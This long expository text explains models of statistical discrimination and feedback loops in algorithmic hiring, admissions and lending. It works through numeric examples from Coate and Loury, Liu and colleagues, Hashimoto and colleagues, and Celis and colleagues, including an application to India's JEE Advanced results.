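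The Greens' low qualification rate benefits nobody. The employer earns 68 per 100 Blue applicants (80 good hires, less 3 for each of 4 bad ones) and 16 per 100 Green applicants. After subtracting what they spend on investment, Blue applicants gain an average of 0.52 and Green applicants 0.08. The Blues would be no worse off if the Greens caught up, because the employer in this model can hire everyone it wants. Coate and Loury prove that whenever a group has more than one equilibrium, both workers and employers do better in the one with the higher qualification rate.

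The employer would also count as unbiased under the usual economic test. Cowgill and Tucker explain that economists call a decision-maker biased if productivity differs between groups at the margin, since this suggests that one group has to meet a higher standard. This employer requires every applicant to have at least a 75% chance of being qualified. An unclear Blue applicant has a 92% chance, because most Blues are qualified, while an unclear Green applicant has a 67% chance.

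Both outcomes exist if the employer's cut-off is higher than the share who invest under the strict rule and no higher than the share who invest under the lenient one. The cut-off is *lq*/(*gp* + *lq*), where *p* is a qualified person's chance of an unclear result and *q* is an unqualified person's. In this example it is 0.6/1.2, or 50%. With the other figures unchanged, both outcomes exist if the loss from a bad hire is more than 2 and up to 12 times the gain from a good one. If the loss is smaller, the employer gives every group the benefit of the doubt and 80% invest. If it is larger, the employer never does, and only 40% invest.

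### Why more data would not correct the 40% belief

The employer had no evidence when it guessed that 45% of Greens were qualified, but by the second cohort it has good evidence that 40% are. It can work this out without hiring the unclear applicants. Since 40% of qualified people pass the test, 16 passes in every 100 Greens mean that 40 in 100 must be qualified, and more test results would give the same answer.

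Liu and colleagues recast this model as an algorithm that an institution retrains after each round, and they assume that the institution has unlimited data. Several equilibria can exist even then, so they don't depend on a shortage of data. In the example, having more data makes the lower outcome more durable. An employer who estimated the Greens' rate from only 100 test results would overestimate it by 10 percentage points or more about one time in twenty. The employer would then accept unclear results, and if the next cohort learned of this in time, 80% of them would invest and the Greens would stay at the higher rate. With 1,000 results, an error of that size almost never happens.

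The employer can also learn little from data collected under one rule about what people would do under another. It knows that 40% of Greens invest when the return is 0.4, but not how many would invest if the return were 0.8. If costs are spread evenly, 80% would. But if every Green who doesn't invest now would face a cost above 0.8, perhaps because the nearest college is far away, still only 40% would. The employer's records would look the same in both cases, but accepting unclear results would help it in the first and lose it money in the second.

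People may then explain the low rate by something inherent in the group. Coate and Loury see it as a common feature of stereotypes that someone with a fixed idea about a group, and evidence to support it, may not consider that their own behaviour produced the evidence. But even employers who understood the trap perfectly could still be stuck in it.

### Whether one employer could break the pattern

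An employer that quietly tries accepting unclear Greens will earn less. Among 100 Greens who have already made their decisions, it will hire 40 qualified and 12 unqualified people and earn 4 instead of 16. The trial will seem to show that the strict rule was right, because it measures only how good the present applicants are, not how future ones would respond to the change.

The employer could instead announce the new rule before the next cohort decides. According to Coate and Loury, however, workers don't know which employer they will meet, so one employer's rule barely affects their decisions. In the example, an employer that offers a tenth of the jobs is too small to gain from the announcement. The return for Greens rises from 0.4 to 0.44, 44% of them invest, and the employer earns about 10 per 100 Green applicants, less than the 16 it earned before. If it offers a quarter of the jobs,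 the return rises to 0.5 and half of the Greens invest. The employer then earns 20, more than before, and every other employer has reason to accept unclear results as well. Once they do, 80% of Greens invest.

The argument that no single employer can help holds for small employers in a large market but fails for a dominant one. A company that supplies the same screening algorithm to a quarter of employers could also tip the market if all its clients adopted the new rule. Coate and Loury accept that a single employer dealing with its own workers would experiment with different promotion standards if it understood how those workers respond. An employer that attributed the low rate to innate ability would see no reason to experiment.

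Even an employer with all the jobs would have to wait to benefit. If becoming qualified takes four years, the employer would earn 12 less per 100 Greens each year for the four cohorts that had already made their decisions. It would then earn 52 more each year, recovering its losses within a year of the first new cohort's arrival. People would also have to believe the announcement. If only a tenth of Greens believed it, 44% would invest, and an employer who judged the policy by that cohort would abandon it. At least a quarter of Greens would have to believe it for the higher rate to become established. The case for experimenting is therefore strong mainly for a patient employer that dominates its market and is known for keeping its word. Without such an employer, employers would have to act together or a government would have to intervene, for instance with a quota, a group-blind rule or a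 subsidy.

### Competition between employers

Economists often argue that competition wears discrimination down, but the argument does not carry over easily to this case. It assumes that when prejudiced employers turn away good workers, a rival can hire those workers cheaply and take business from the prejudiced employers. Here, a rival that hired all the unclear Greens, whom other employers turn away, would gain 24 from the qualified ones and lose 36 on the rest.

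Competition might even make things worse for the Greens. Since a Blue applicant is worth more than four times as much to an employer as a Green one, employers would like to attract Blues with higher pay or avoid Greens altogether. Coate and Loury assume that equal-pay and fair-hiring laws prevent employers from doing either.

They also assume that all employers hold the same beliefs, which makes sense once everyone has hired from the same pool for a while. They leave open how the market would reach shared beliefs if employers began with different ones, or if workers could choose which employers to approach. Different beliefs would help the Greens in the example. If 30% of employers began by thinking well enough of Greens to accept unclear results, the return would be 0.52 and 52% of Greens would invest. The pessimistic employers would then find that their beliefs were too low and change their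 rules. Only a quarter of employers need to be optimistic to start this process, so a low rate can last only if pessimism is widespread at the start. If Greens could also seek out the optimistic employers, even fewer of those employers would be needed.

Competition can also help by encouraging better testing. Employers reject 24 qualified people in every 100 Greens, and a firm that could identify them would profit. Cowgill and Tucker argue more generally that firms have a commercial motive to make accurate predictions, though they may lack the awareness or expertise to do so. In the example, a better but still imperfect test would be enough. If qualified people passed 60% of the time instead of 40%, the strict rule would lead 60% of Greens to invest. That would meet the employer's cut-off, which would also be 60%, so the employer would accept unclear results and the lower outcome would disappear.

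This requires most employers to have the better test. Cowgill and Tucker note that firms may have little incentive to share such innovations, and a firm that kept the test to itself would raise the return only for Greens who expected to apply there.

### Why a group stays at the lower rate

The Greens end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them, though none of them chooses it. Someone whose cost is 0.6 would invest if she were a Blue, for a return of 0.8. As a Green she can expect only 0.4, so investing would lose her 0.2. Even if she invested anyway, one more qualified person would not change the employer's rule. Coate and Loury point out that a worker who invests makes her group look better and so leads employers to relax their standards for everyone in it, but she has no reason to consider this benefit to others.

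The Greens would need to make only a small sacrifice to change the employer's rule. Forty in 100 already invest, and the employer would change its rule at 50. The ten people with the next-lowest costs, between 0.4 and 0.5, would lose an average of 0.05 each by investing, or 0.5 in total. The next 100 Greens would then be better off by 44 in total. But the ten would bear the loss, while a later cohort would get the benefit. The ten would also have to know that they were the right people to invest, and trust each other to do it. A school or community organisation could solve the problem in this example by paying them 0.1 each, but only because the example specifies everyone's costs.

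The theory does not determine which group will end up with the lower rate, since the groups are identical and could just as well trade places; that depends on history. Suppose a law once barred Greens from these jobs. No Green would have had a reason to qualify, so when the law ended, employers would have been right to think that hardly any were qualified. They would have hired the few who passed and rejected those with unclear results, and the Greens' rate would have risen to 40% and stopped there. The law would thus continue to hold down the Greens' rate after it had ended, even if any prejudice behind it had also disappeared.

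Pessimism among workers can have the same effect. If Greens expect employers to reject unclear results, only 40% invest, even if employers had planned to accept such results. Employers then reject them, as the Greens expected. *Complementary Bias* (Craig and Fryer, 2017) models uncertainty on both sides. Firms try to infer whether workers have invested, while workers try to infer whether firms have made the investments, such as mentoring or training, that would allow them to thrive there. When there are several equilibria, either side's beliefs can create and sustain a difference between groups. It is therefore hard to tell from the outcome alone whose beliefs would have to change.

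The cohort-by-cohort forecast is also less reliable because outcomes depend on expectations. In the table, the Greens stay at 40% because the employer relies on the previous cohort and applicants respond to the current rule. If a credible public campaign convinced everyone at once that the Greens' rate was about to rise to 80%, Greens would invest and employers would accept them, with no gradual climb from 40%. An equilibrium that is stable against small errors may therefore not survive a coordinated change in expectations.

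### Beliefs that are simply wrong

So far, the employer's belief has been accurate once the process has settled. Escudé and colleagues observe that most research on statistical discrimination assumes accurate beliefs, but that recent work gives reasons to doubt that assumption. They cite a 2019 study by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg, in which StackExchange users appeared to misjudge the relative abilities of women and men, and two other studies, which found that US employers and bail judges held mistaken beliefs about racial differences in crime.

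More information can correct a belief of this kind. Escudé and colleagues show that if firms underrate a group, observing more about its individual members can raise the group's average pay, because the mistaken opinion then counts for less. But extra information narrows the pay gap between two equally skilled groups only under strict conditions, and can otherwise widen it. They distinguish their subject from the "bad equilibria" of models that follow Arrow, where the prior opinion is true. An auditor can make the same distinction by comparing the employer's belief with the group's actual qualification rate. If the employer thinks that 40% of Greens are qualified and the true figure is 80%, more data can correct its belief.

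However, a mistaken belief may become true before anyone corrects it. Suppose 80% of the current Greens are qualified, but a new manager believes that only 40% are and starts rejecting those with unclear results. Of every 100 Greens, 32 will pass, twice as many as the manager expected. If the manager notices and restores the old rule before the next cohort decides whether to invest, the mistake does no lasting harm. If the next cohort reacts to the strict rule first, only 40% of them will invest, which makes the belief true. Whether better information helps therefore depends on how often the employer checks its beliefs and how quickly people learn about its rules.

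Some mistakes survive because of what the employer chooses to observe. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) surveys models in which the decision-maker's choices determine what it learns, and models in which people do not revise their beliefs by the standard rules of probability. In the example, suppose the employer is right that 40% of Greens are qualified but wrong about the test. It thinks 20% of unqualified Greens get an unclear result, when only 10% do. Out of every 100 Greens, 24 qualified and 6 unqualified people then get unclear results. Since 80% of these applicants are qualified, the employer should accept them. But it never hires them, so the selective labels problem keeps it from noticing its mistake.

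Here a quiet trial on a small random sample would help the employer, unlike the trial by an employer whose beliefs were correct. The employer would find that the unclear applicants were better than it had thought and start accepting them, which would raise the return for later Greens to 0.9. Sometimes the data already contain such a trial by accident because, as Cowgill and Tucker note, inconsistent human decisions can act as experiments. If recruiters used to hire some unclear applicants on a whim, an algorithm trained on their records could learn that those applicants did well.

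## Following groups that differ as the algorithm is retrained

In Coate and Loury's model, the two groups are identical and employers can set a separate standard for each, so what one group does has no effect on the other. In practice, qualified people from different groups often look different on paper, and institutions usually apply one rule to everyone because the law restricts the use of group membership or they do not record it. One group's investment then changes the rule that the other group faces. Liu and colleagues model this case.

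### One rule for everyone

The rule in this model can use any number of features, such as test scores, work history and letters. Each round starts with the institution refitting it. The institution knows what share of each group was qualified in the last cohort, and it chooses the rule that maximises its total gain:

sum over groups of *n* × [*g* × TPR × π − *l* × FPR × (1 − π)]

Here *n* is the group's share of applicants, π is its qualification rate, and *g* and *l* are the institution's gain from a good admission and loss from a bad one. A new cohort then responds to the rule, and its members' decisions set the qualification rates for the next refit.

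Liu and colleagues call a setting *realizable* if some available rule classifies everyone in every group correctly. No other rule can do better, whatever the qualification rates are, so the institution has no reason to change the rule unless nobody qualifies. Every group therefore invests as much as the reward can justify.

A nearly perfect rule is almost as good. Liu and colleagues prove this for a single group when *g* equals *l*. If some rule misjudges at most 1% of qualified people and at most 1% of unqualified people, and the qualification rate starts between 20% and 80%, the return stays at or above 95% of the reward. With errors of 5%, the guaranteed minimum drops to 75%. The proof also requires that enough people invest at these returns to keep the qualification rate within that range. An institution can check its data for such a rule, but the check is reliable only if the institution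 knows the outcomes of people it rejected.

### Coached and uncoached applicants

The difficulty arises when each group has its own perfect rule but no single rule is perfect for both. Liu and colleagues give an example with a test scored from 0 to 1, rescaled here to run from 0 to 100. In one group, everyone who scores above 40 is qualified and everyone below is not. In the other, the dividing line is 80. This could happen if the second group has had coaching that raises scores without adding skill. Within each group, qualified people's scores are spread evenly above the line and unqualified people's evenly below it. The reward is 0.6, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, and the groups are the same size. The gain from admitting a qualified person equals the loss from admitting an unqualified one.

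A threshold of 40 perfectly separates qualified from unqualified uncoached applicants, so their return is the full 0.6 and 60% of them invest. All qualified coached applicants also pass at this threshold, but so do half of the unqualified ones, so the return for coached applicants is 0.3. A threshold of 80 perfectly separates coached applicants, but only a third of qualified uncoached applicants reach it, so the return for uncoached applicants is 0.2. The table shows the results per 100 applicants from each group.

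| Threshold | Uncoached: qualified | Coached: qualified | Uncoached: accepted | Coached: accepted | Institution's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 65 | 55 |
| 57 | 43 | 43 | 31 | 59 | 57 |
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 7 | 60 | 67 |

All three rows are equilibria, but only the top and bottom ones are stable. With the threshold at 40, raising it to 80 would exclude 35 unqualified coached applicants but also 40 qualified uncoached ones, so the institution keeps it at 40. With the threshold at 80, lowering it to 40 would add 13 qualified uncoached applicants but also 20 unqualified coached ones, so the institution keeps it at 80.

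With the threshold at 57, the institution would earn the same from any threshold between 40 and 80, because the gains and losses from moving it would cancel out exactly. If the next cohort had 44 qualified uncoached applicants instead of 43, the best threshold would drop to 40, and the two groups in the following cohort would be 60% and 30% qualified. With 42, the best threshold would jump to 80. Ordinary year-to-year variation would therefore upset the only outcome in which both groups invest equally.

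The institution earns the most in the bottom row, which has the fewest qualified people (80 out of 200, compared with 90 in the top row). Liu and colleagues find no general ranking, so the institution could prefer the lenient rule with other figures. But its profit is a poor guide to which rule encourages more investment.

The acceptance rates in the top row, 60% and 65%, would easily pass the four-fifths test. But coached applicants are only half as likely as the other group to be qualified, because an algorithm that overrates them gives them little reason to study.

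Both stable outcomes exist only if the reward is between about 0.55 and 0.69. With a smaller reward, so few uncoached people qualify that the institution always returns to 80. With a larger reward, so many of them qualify that it always returns to 40.

### When the rule settles and when it cycles

In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, neither group scores higher than the other. Applicants might have a written score and a practical score, with the same spread in both groups. On a graph of the two scores, a straight line separates the qualified from the unqualified in each group, but the lines run in different directions because written work is the better sign of skill in one group and practical work in the other. If the lines are 45 degrees apart, an algorithm that uses one group's line for everyone judges that group perfectly but accepts 75% of the other group's qualified members and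 25% of its unqualified members. With a reward of 0.8 and evenly spread investment costs, 80% of the group judged perfectly would invest, compared with 40% of the other group.

The result of retraining depends on which mistakes hurt the institution more. If it gains 2 from admitting a qualified person and loses 1 from admitting an unqualified one, mistakes do the most harm in the group with more qualified people. The institution therefore keeps the admission rule that works best for that group, and whichever group starts ahead stays ahead.

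If the institution gains 1 from admitting a qualified person and loses 2 from admitting an unqualified one, its losses from mistakes are largest in the group with more unqualified people. It therefore switches to the line that suits that group. That group's qualification rate rises to 80% and the other's falls to 40%, so the institution switches back at the next refit. The rule alternates indefinitely, and neither group's rate settles.

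In this cycle, each group's rate averages 60%. A line fixed midway between the two would keep both groups at 60% every year and would earn the institution 85 per 200 applicants instead of 80. But the institution would have to stop refitting, because any small difference between the groups would restart the cycle. Fitting the algorithm to several past cohorts together would make the switches less frequent but wouldn't end them. The model also assumes that each cohort is judged by the rule it responded to. If people take longer to train than the time between refits, the rule they prepared for may have changed by the time they apply.

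Cycles can occur even when both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the institution. This happens in the coaching example if the dividing lines are 20 and 50 and the reward is 0.8. At a threshold of 20, 80% of uncoached and 32% of coached applicants are qualified, and the institution does better by moving to 50. Then 50% of uncoached and 80% of coached applicants are qualified, and it does better by moving back to 20. There is an equilibrium in between, with about 61.5% of each group qualified, but it is unstable. In the main text of Liu and colleagues' paper, the ends of the range of rewards for two stable outcomes are reversed, so using that range here would wrongly predict two stable outcomes. The appendix gives the correct range.

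Different costs can make one group's disadvantage permanent. Suppose, in the earlier case where a good admission gains 2, that costs in one group run from 0 to 2.5 instead of 0 to 1. Even with the line that suits it perfectly, only 32% of this group would invest, compared with 40% of the other group under the same line. The institution therefore always ends up with the line that suits the other group. The rates settle at 16% and 80%, so costs that are 2.5 times as high produce a fivefold difference in qualification.

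### The credit-score simulation

In practice, no rule is likely to be perfect even for one group. Liu and colleagues simulated this case using credit scores from a 2007 Federal Reserve report, which was based on a sample of 301,536 TransUnion scores from 2003. The report gives only aggregate figures, divided by race, and counts people as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. For each of four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White), Liu and colleagues fitted one smooth curve to the scores of people who repaid and another to the scores of people who defaulted. The two curves overlapped substantially in every group.

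The other parts of the simulation are assumptions. People with the means to repay always do, and everyone else always defaults. People acquire the means through a costly investment, such as job preparation classes, and then receive scores like those of existing repayers in their group. Liu and colleagues chose the distributions of costs, in some runs specifically to produce more than one stable outcome.

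Liu and colleagues call the exercise illustrative and warn against treating it as policy advice. The data are a snapshot, so they don't show how anyone responded to a lender's rule, and the researchers note that collecting data on those responses would require randomised trials. A capable business owner may also default because of an economic shock that no investment could have prevented.

The simulation shows that the patterns in the simple examples can persist with realistic, overlapping scores. Group-specific rules helped some groups and hurt others, and subsidies usually raised the qualification rate of the group that received them. In one run with group-specific rules, a large subsidy to the Black group started a cycle, and Liu and colleagues report the average rate over that cycle. An auditor who measured the rate in a single year of such a cycle could easily mistake it for a trend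 or a settled outcome.

### Who still invests and who gets in

A group's qualification rate also does not show changes in which of its members are qualified. In the coaching example, suppose a software update raises the threshold from 40 to 80 and the institution keeps it there for two cohorts before refitting. The first cohort has already decided whether to invest.

| Cohort | Uncoached: qualified | Uncoached: accepted | Coached: qualified | Coached: accepted | Uncoached share of those accepted |
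|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 60 | 60 | 30 | 65 | 48% |
| First after it | 60 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| Second after it | 20 | 7 | 60 | 60 | 10% |

The uncoached group's share of places drops by 8 points at once and by another 30 when the next cohort responds, so an audit in the first year would miss most of the damage. If the institution refit the algorithm after the first cohort, it would still find that 40 was the better threshold and go back to it, but after the second cohort it would find that 80 was better and keep it.

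Before the update, every uncoached person with a cost below 0.6 invested, but afterwards only those with costs below 0.2 do. If costs mainly reflect money and free time, the group's remaining successful applicants will be its better-off members. Their success is weak evidence of whether investing would be worthwhile for the others, and if an institution asked them about obstacles, it would hear about fewer than the people who gave up had faced.

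Such changes can also distort the true positive rate. Take a group with 40 qualified applicants, half of whom have well-connected families. The algorithm accepts 80% of the well-connected and 40% of the rest, or 60% overall. If half of those without connections stop investing, the overall rate rises to 67%, although the algorithm treats nobody better. An auditor would have to compare people with similar backgrounds across years to detect this.

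### People who leave the applicant pool

People can also respond to an algorithm by leaving. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models a service, such as speech recognition, that users abandon when it makes too many mistakes. In each round, a group consists of the users who stayed from the previous round plus a fixed number of newcomers. The developer retrains on current users to minimise the average error, so a group that shrinks as a share of users has less influence on the next model.

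In the simulation, two groups start with 1,000 users each and gain 1,000 newcomers each per round. The share of a group that leaves each round equals the model's error rate for that group. The initial model works well for both groups, but the best model for either group is right only half the time for the other. Random variation gives one group slightly more users, retraining then favours that group, and after 500 rounds the other supplies almost none of the data. Some of its members remain, because under the simulation's formula a group with a 50% error rate would settle at 2,000 users, while one with a 1% error rate would grow towards 100,000.

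Hashimoto and colleagues also tested whether worse service would drive people away. They trained text-autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets with different proportions of African-American and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to copy tweets in one of the dialects using one of the systems, and to say whether they would keep using it. Among workers copying African-American English tweets, the share who would stay rose from 70% to 85% under a training method that gives extra weight to the people a model serves worst. The workers reported their intentions after one short task, in an assigned dialect that might not be their own, and the researchers simulated the later rounds. They describe their method as unsuitable for loans or admissions, because the people it protects may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

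In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) extend this to algorithms with fairness constraints. They prove that if a smaller share of users brings a group worse treatment, and worse treatment drives more of its members away, then once the group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling. This can happen even if the algorithm uses the same threshold for both groups or accepts both at the same rate. The shares hold steady if the constraint equalises whatever makes people leave. If people leave because of errors, the algorithm should equalise error rates, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that in lending and hiring, people may leave because they are rejected. In one version of their model, people the algorithm treats worse make an extra effort to improve their features. If features change slowly enough, the disadvantaged group's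 share falls even faster than it would without that effort.

These models count all errors alike, but Liu and colleagues point out that applicants for jobs or college places would not. In the coaching example with a threshold of 40, the algorithm wrongly accepts 35 of every 100 coached applicants and wrongly rejects none. Coached applicants therefore have good reason to keep applying and little reason to study, whereas a model in which errors drive people away would predict that they leave.

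An institution can't always tell whether members of a group are leaving or investing less. The table shows three changes that each halve the number of qualified applicants from a group of 1,000 people, all of whom apply at the start.

| What changes | Applicants | Qualified applicants | Rate among applicants | Qualified people in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 400 |
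| 200 people stop investing | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 200 |
| 200 qualified people stop applying | 800 | 200 | 25% | 400 |
| 500 people stop applying at random | 500 | 200 | 40% | 400 |

The group has lost skills only in the second row. In the last two, the same number of people are qualified, but some now apply elsewhere or not at all. The qualification rate among applicants could even rise if rejection drives away mostly unqualified people. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs information about people who did not apply, such as school records or a survey of the whole group. The two responses can also reinforce each other, since someone who doesn't intend to apply has less reason to train, and someone who hasn't trained has less reason to apply.

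### Other models of long-run qualification

Some researchers do not model the decision to invest and instead specify directly how acceptance or rejection changes a person's later chance of being qualified. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) uses this approach to compare the lasting effects of different fairness constraints and finds that the same constraint can have opposite effects in different settings. In lending, for example, a rule that gives a group more loans will leave more of its members creditworthy if loans help their businesses grow, but fewer if easy approval makes borrowers careless. The analysis covers only cases with a single equilibrium, so it does not address the multiple outcomes and cycles that Liu and colleagues found.

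Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, try to separate the algorithm's contribution to a gap between groups from other causes. They measure how much each group's qualifications improve over many rounds, and split the difference between groups into the direct effect of the decisions, their delayed effect through people's later circumstances, and a remainder due to the environment alone. Their baseline is an imaginary policy that rejects everybody. If members of a richer group would take evening classes even under that policy, the algorithm did not cause the part of the gap that comes from those classes. An auditor wants roughly this breakdown, but calculating it requires the probability that each kind of person improves after each decision. Probabilities estimated under one rule may be wrong for another if people's responses depend on what the rule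 rewards.

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) reports the most optimistic results. In its model, a person's score rises after a success, such as repaying a loan, falls after a failure, and stays the same after a rejection. Narrowing the gap between two groups' average scores in a single round can cost a lender almost all its profit, even if the groups are nearly identical. Over many rounds, a lender can do much better by accepting everyone whose score is likely to rise, including people it initially expects to lose money on. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap and earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit.

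Jabbari and Wang use "investment" to mean the lender's early losses, not the borrowers' effort. Borrowers in their model cannot respond to easier acceptance by preparing less, whereas coached applicants do when the threshold is 40. Their policy is therefore most promising where people learn mainly from being accepted, as a new borrower or trainee might, and less so where they must acquire the skill before they apply.

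The calculations for the coaching example also assume that the institution learns each group's true qualification rate. With a threshold of 80, it accepts only qualified applicants, so its records contain no mistakes. But it rejects uncoached applicants with scores between 40 and 80, all of whom are qualified, and never learns how they would have done. If it relied on those records alone, it could stay at 80 even if many more uncoached people began to qualify. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this selective labels problem in a model where the institution's decisions also change the later population, and considers several goals, including equal qualification rates and equal true positive rates. These goals can conflict. In the coaching example, both groups are equally likely to be qualified when the threshold is 57, but the algorithm then accepts every qualified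 coached applicant and only 71% of the qualified uncoached ones.

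## Allowing for competition over a fixed number of places

In Coate and Loury's model, an employer can hire everyone it thinks good enough. But most colleges and many employers have a fixed number of places and accept the highest scorers until the places run out, so the threshold depends on how well the other applicants score. The strict rule in the earlier bell-curve example accepts about 13% of applicants and gives a return of 0.24. If a college has places for only 13% and all of an applicant's rivals become qualified, the threshold rises from 1.5 to about 2.1 and her return drops to 0.11. If none of them becomes qualified, the threshold falls and her return rises to 0.32.

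Groups can therefore affect each other's incentives even when the institution measures everyone accurately and treats them alike. If one group tries less hard, the threshold falls and places become easier for the other group to get.

### A fair contest that one group values less

In *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a fair contest, in which an institution measures merit without error and gives its places to the people with the most. The two groups differ only in what their members expect to gain from a place. A place is worth a fraction ρ (rho) as much to someone in the disadvantaged group as to their counterpart in the advantaged group, so if ρ is 0.9, a place worth $20,000 to the advantaged person is worth $18,000 to the disadvantaged one. The disadvantaged group may, rightly or wrongly, expect lower pay after selection. Celis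 and colleagues suggest that biased salary advice from language models could lower these expectations further.

In the basic version, everyone starts with the same ability and merit depends only on effort, which people cannot recover if they are rejected. With thousands of applicants, people can predict the lowest successful score, *t*. Effort below *t* is not enough to get a place and effort beyond *t* is unnecessary, so each person puts in either exactly *t* or nothing. If effort and the value of a place are measured in the same units, the people who compete are those who value a place at *t* or more.

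The threshold settles where the number of such people equals the number of places. If it were lower, there would be more competitors than places, and some would try slightly harder to be sure of getting in. If it were higher, some places would be left over and people could win them with less effort. The threshold is also the same for both groups, because if the successful members of one group were working harder than those of the other, they could ease off and still get in. In symbols, *t* solves:

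(1 − α) × *F*₁(*t*) + α × *F*₂(*t*) = 1 − *c*

Here α is the disadvantaged group's share of applicants, *c* is the share of applicants selected, and *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the shares of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups who value a place at less than *t*.

### One place for every ten applicants

Suppose the groups are the same size and the institution selects 10% of applicants. Values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the advantaged group and from 0 to ρ in the disadvantaged group.

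| ρ | Threshold | Advantaged group selected | Disadvantaged group selected | Disadvantaged rate as share of advantaged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| 0.976 | 0.89 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 14.7% | 5.3% | 36% |
| 0.85 | 0.83 | 17.3% | 2.7% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |

If the disadvantaged group values places 10% less than the advantaged group (ρ = 0.9), its members are selected at 36% of the other group's rate. Their average effort is 0.045, half of what it would be if the groups valued places equally. The advantaged group's average rises from 0.09 to 0.126, because the lower threshold draws in people who would otherwise not have tried. For the disadvantaged group's selection rate to reach four-fifths of the other group's, ρ has to be at least 0.976. When ρ is 0.8 or below, nobody in the disadvantaged group competes, because the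 advantaged group alone has enough people willing to make an effort of 0.8 to fill every place.

A small difference has such a large effect mainly because the institution is so selective. Only people who value a place very highly compete, and few of them belong to the disadvantaged group. If there were places for half of all applicants, the disadvantaged group would be selected at 80% of the other group's rate even with ρ at 0.8. The limit on places slightly reduces the effect because the threshold falls as people drop out. If the institution had kept the threshold fixed at 0.9, no one in a group with ρ below 0.9 would have competed.

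### How much depends on the assumptions

The sharp cut-off at 0.8 arises because evenly spread values have a maximum. Celis and colleagues also give solutions for other distributions, and for people who start with different abilities and need effort only to make up the rest of the score. The table applies these solutions to the same contest and shows the disadvantaged group's selection rate as a share of the other group's.

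| Distribution of values | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 36% | 0% |
| Evenly spread, with starting ability also spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 70% | 47% |
| Bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 | 41% | 15% |
| Long upper tail (a Pareto distribution) | 81% | 64% |

With a bell curve, the decline is steep, but some of the group always keeps competing. Differences in ability soften the decline much more, because an able person needs little extra effort and may compete even for a modest reward. In the long-tailed case, a few people in each group value a place many times more than the typical person does. The ratio is then ρ², however selective the institution is, so a 10% difference in value passes the four-fifths test. The direction of the effect is the same in all four cases, but its size depends on people's values and abilities, which an auditor would rarely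 know.

The basic version forecasts poorly when applied to actual pay. Celis and colleagues cite US women's median earnings as 83.1% of men's in 2021. If women valued a place at 83% of what men did, the basic version predicts that a college taking one applicant in ten would admit women at 9% of the men's rate. Yet they also report that women outnumber men in the college-educated US labour force. This may be partly because a woman who would earn little without a degree can gain more from one than a man does, even if she still earns less than he does afterwards. Celis and colleagues allow for this, and note that the disadvantaged group may have the most to gain in education, housing and credit.

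The all-or-nothing choice also depends on people being exactly rational and knowing how many places there are, how rivals value those places and how rivals will behave. An applicant who misjudges the threshold might work hard and just miss it, and another might study because she enjoys the subject. Such behaviour would make the split between competing and giving up less sharp. A small pool of applicants would have the same effect, because nobody could be sure where the threshold would fall. In simulations with ρ at 0.8 and places for 20% of applicants, behaviour came close to the formula once there were about 600 people.

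### India's JEE Advanced exam

Celis and colleagues apply the model to JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs). In 2024, 139,180 men and 41,020 women took the exam. Of these, 28.9% of the men and 19.4% of the women qualified, so the women's rate was 67% of the men's. If values are evenly spread, the model produces this gap when women value qualifying 0.88 times as much as men do.

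This figure is inferred from exam results, not measured from what women expected. The formula attributes the whole gap to a difference in value, so if girls had less access to coaching, for example, that would also lower the estimated ρ. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed distribution. The same exam results would give about 0.94 with the bell curve in the table above and 0.82 with the long-tailed distribution. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that ρ cannot be observed directly, and that estimating it properly would take surveys, records of effort or further assumptions about costs.

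The following year's results show how hard ρ is to interpret. According to JEE (Advanced) (2025), 32.3% of men and 22.7% of women qualified, so the women's rate rose to 70% of the men's. But the formula gives a ρ of 0.876, slightly below the previous year's 0.882. A larger share of all candidates qualified in 2025, and under the model, that increase should have narrowed the gap more than it did.

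Qualifying also does not guarantee a place. Gurukripa's *JEE ADVANCED 2024* (2024), a coaching company's summary of the official report, lists 48,248 qualified candidates for 17,760 seats. Women and men do not compete for those seats in a single pool. *IIT Madras Releases JEE Advanced 2024 Final Report*, from ALLEN, another coaching company, reports that 3,480 women took seats through a female pool that included extra seats, while the gender-neutral pool admitted 15 women and 14,200 men. By these figures, 8.5% of the women who sat the exam and 10.2% of the men got a seat, so the women's rate was 84% of the men's. The case shows how to fit the model to data, but it is not evidence that women studied less because they expected less from an IIT.

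### Telling a low reward from a biased score

A biased algorithm could produce the same selection rates as a fair contest in which one group values the places less. Suppose both groups value places equally, but the algorithm credits the disadvantaged group with only 90% of its effort. Its members then have to make an effort of *t*/0.9 to reach the threshold *t*. Celis and colleagues extend their model to scores that treat groups differently, and for this case it again gives selection rates of 14.7% and 5.3%.

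In the fair contest, everyone who gets in has made an effort of 0.85. Under the biased score, successful applicants from the disadvantaged group have made an effort of 0.95, and the other successful applicants 0.85. If effort builds skill, the disadvantaged group's successful applicants should then perform better than the rest once selected. An auditor who finds this pattern has reason to suspect the score. If successful applicants from both groups perform equally well, a lower expected reward is a more likely explanation than a biased score, although differences in starting ability or treatment on the job could obscure either pattern.

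The distinction matters because correcting the algorithm would not help people who expect too little from a place. They would need better pay or treatment after selection or, if their expectations are mistaken, accurate information about what a place is worth.

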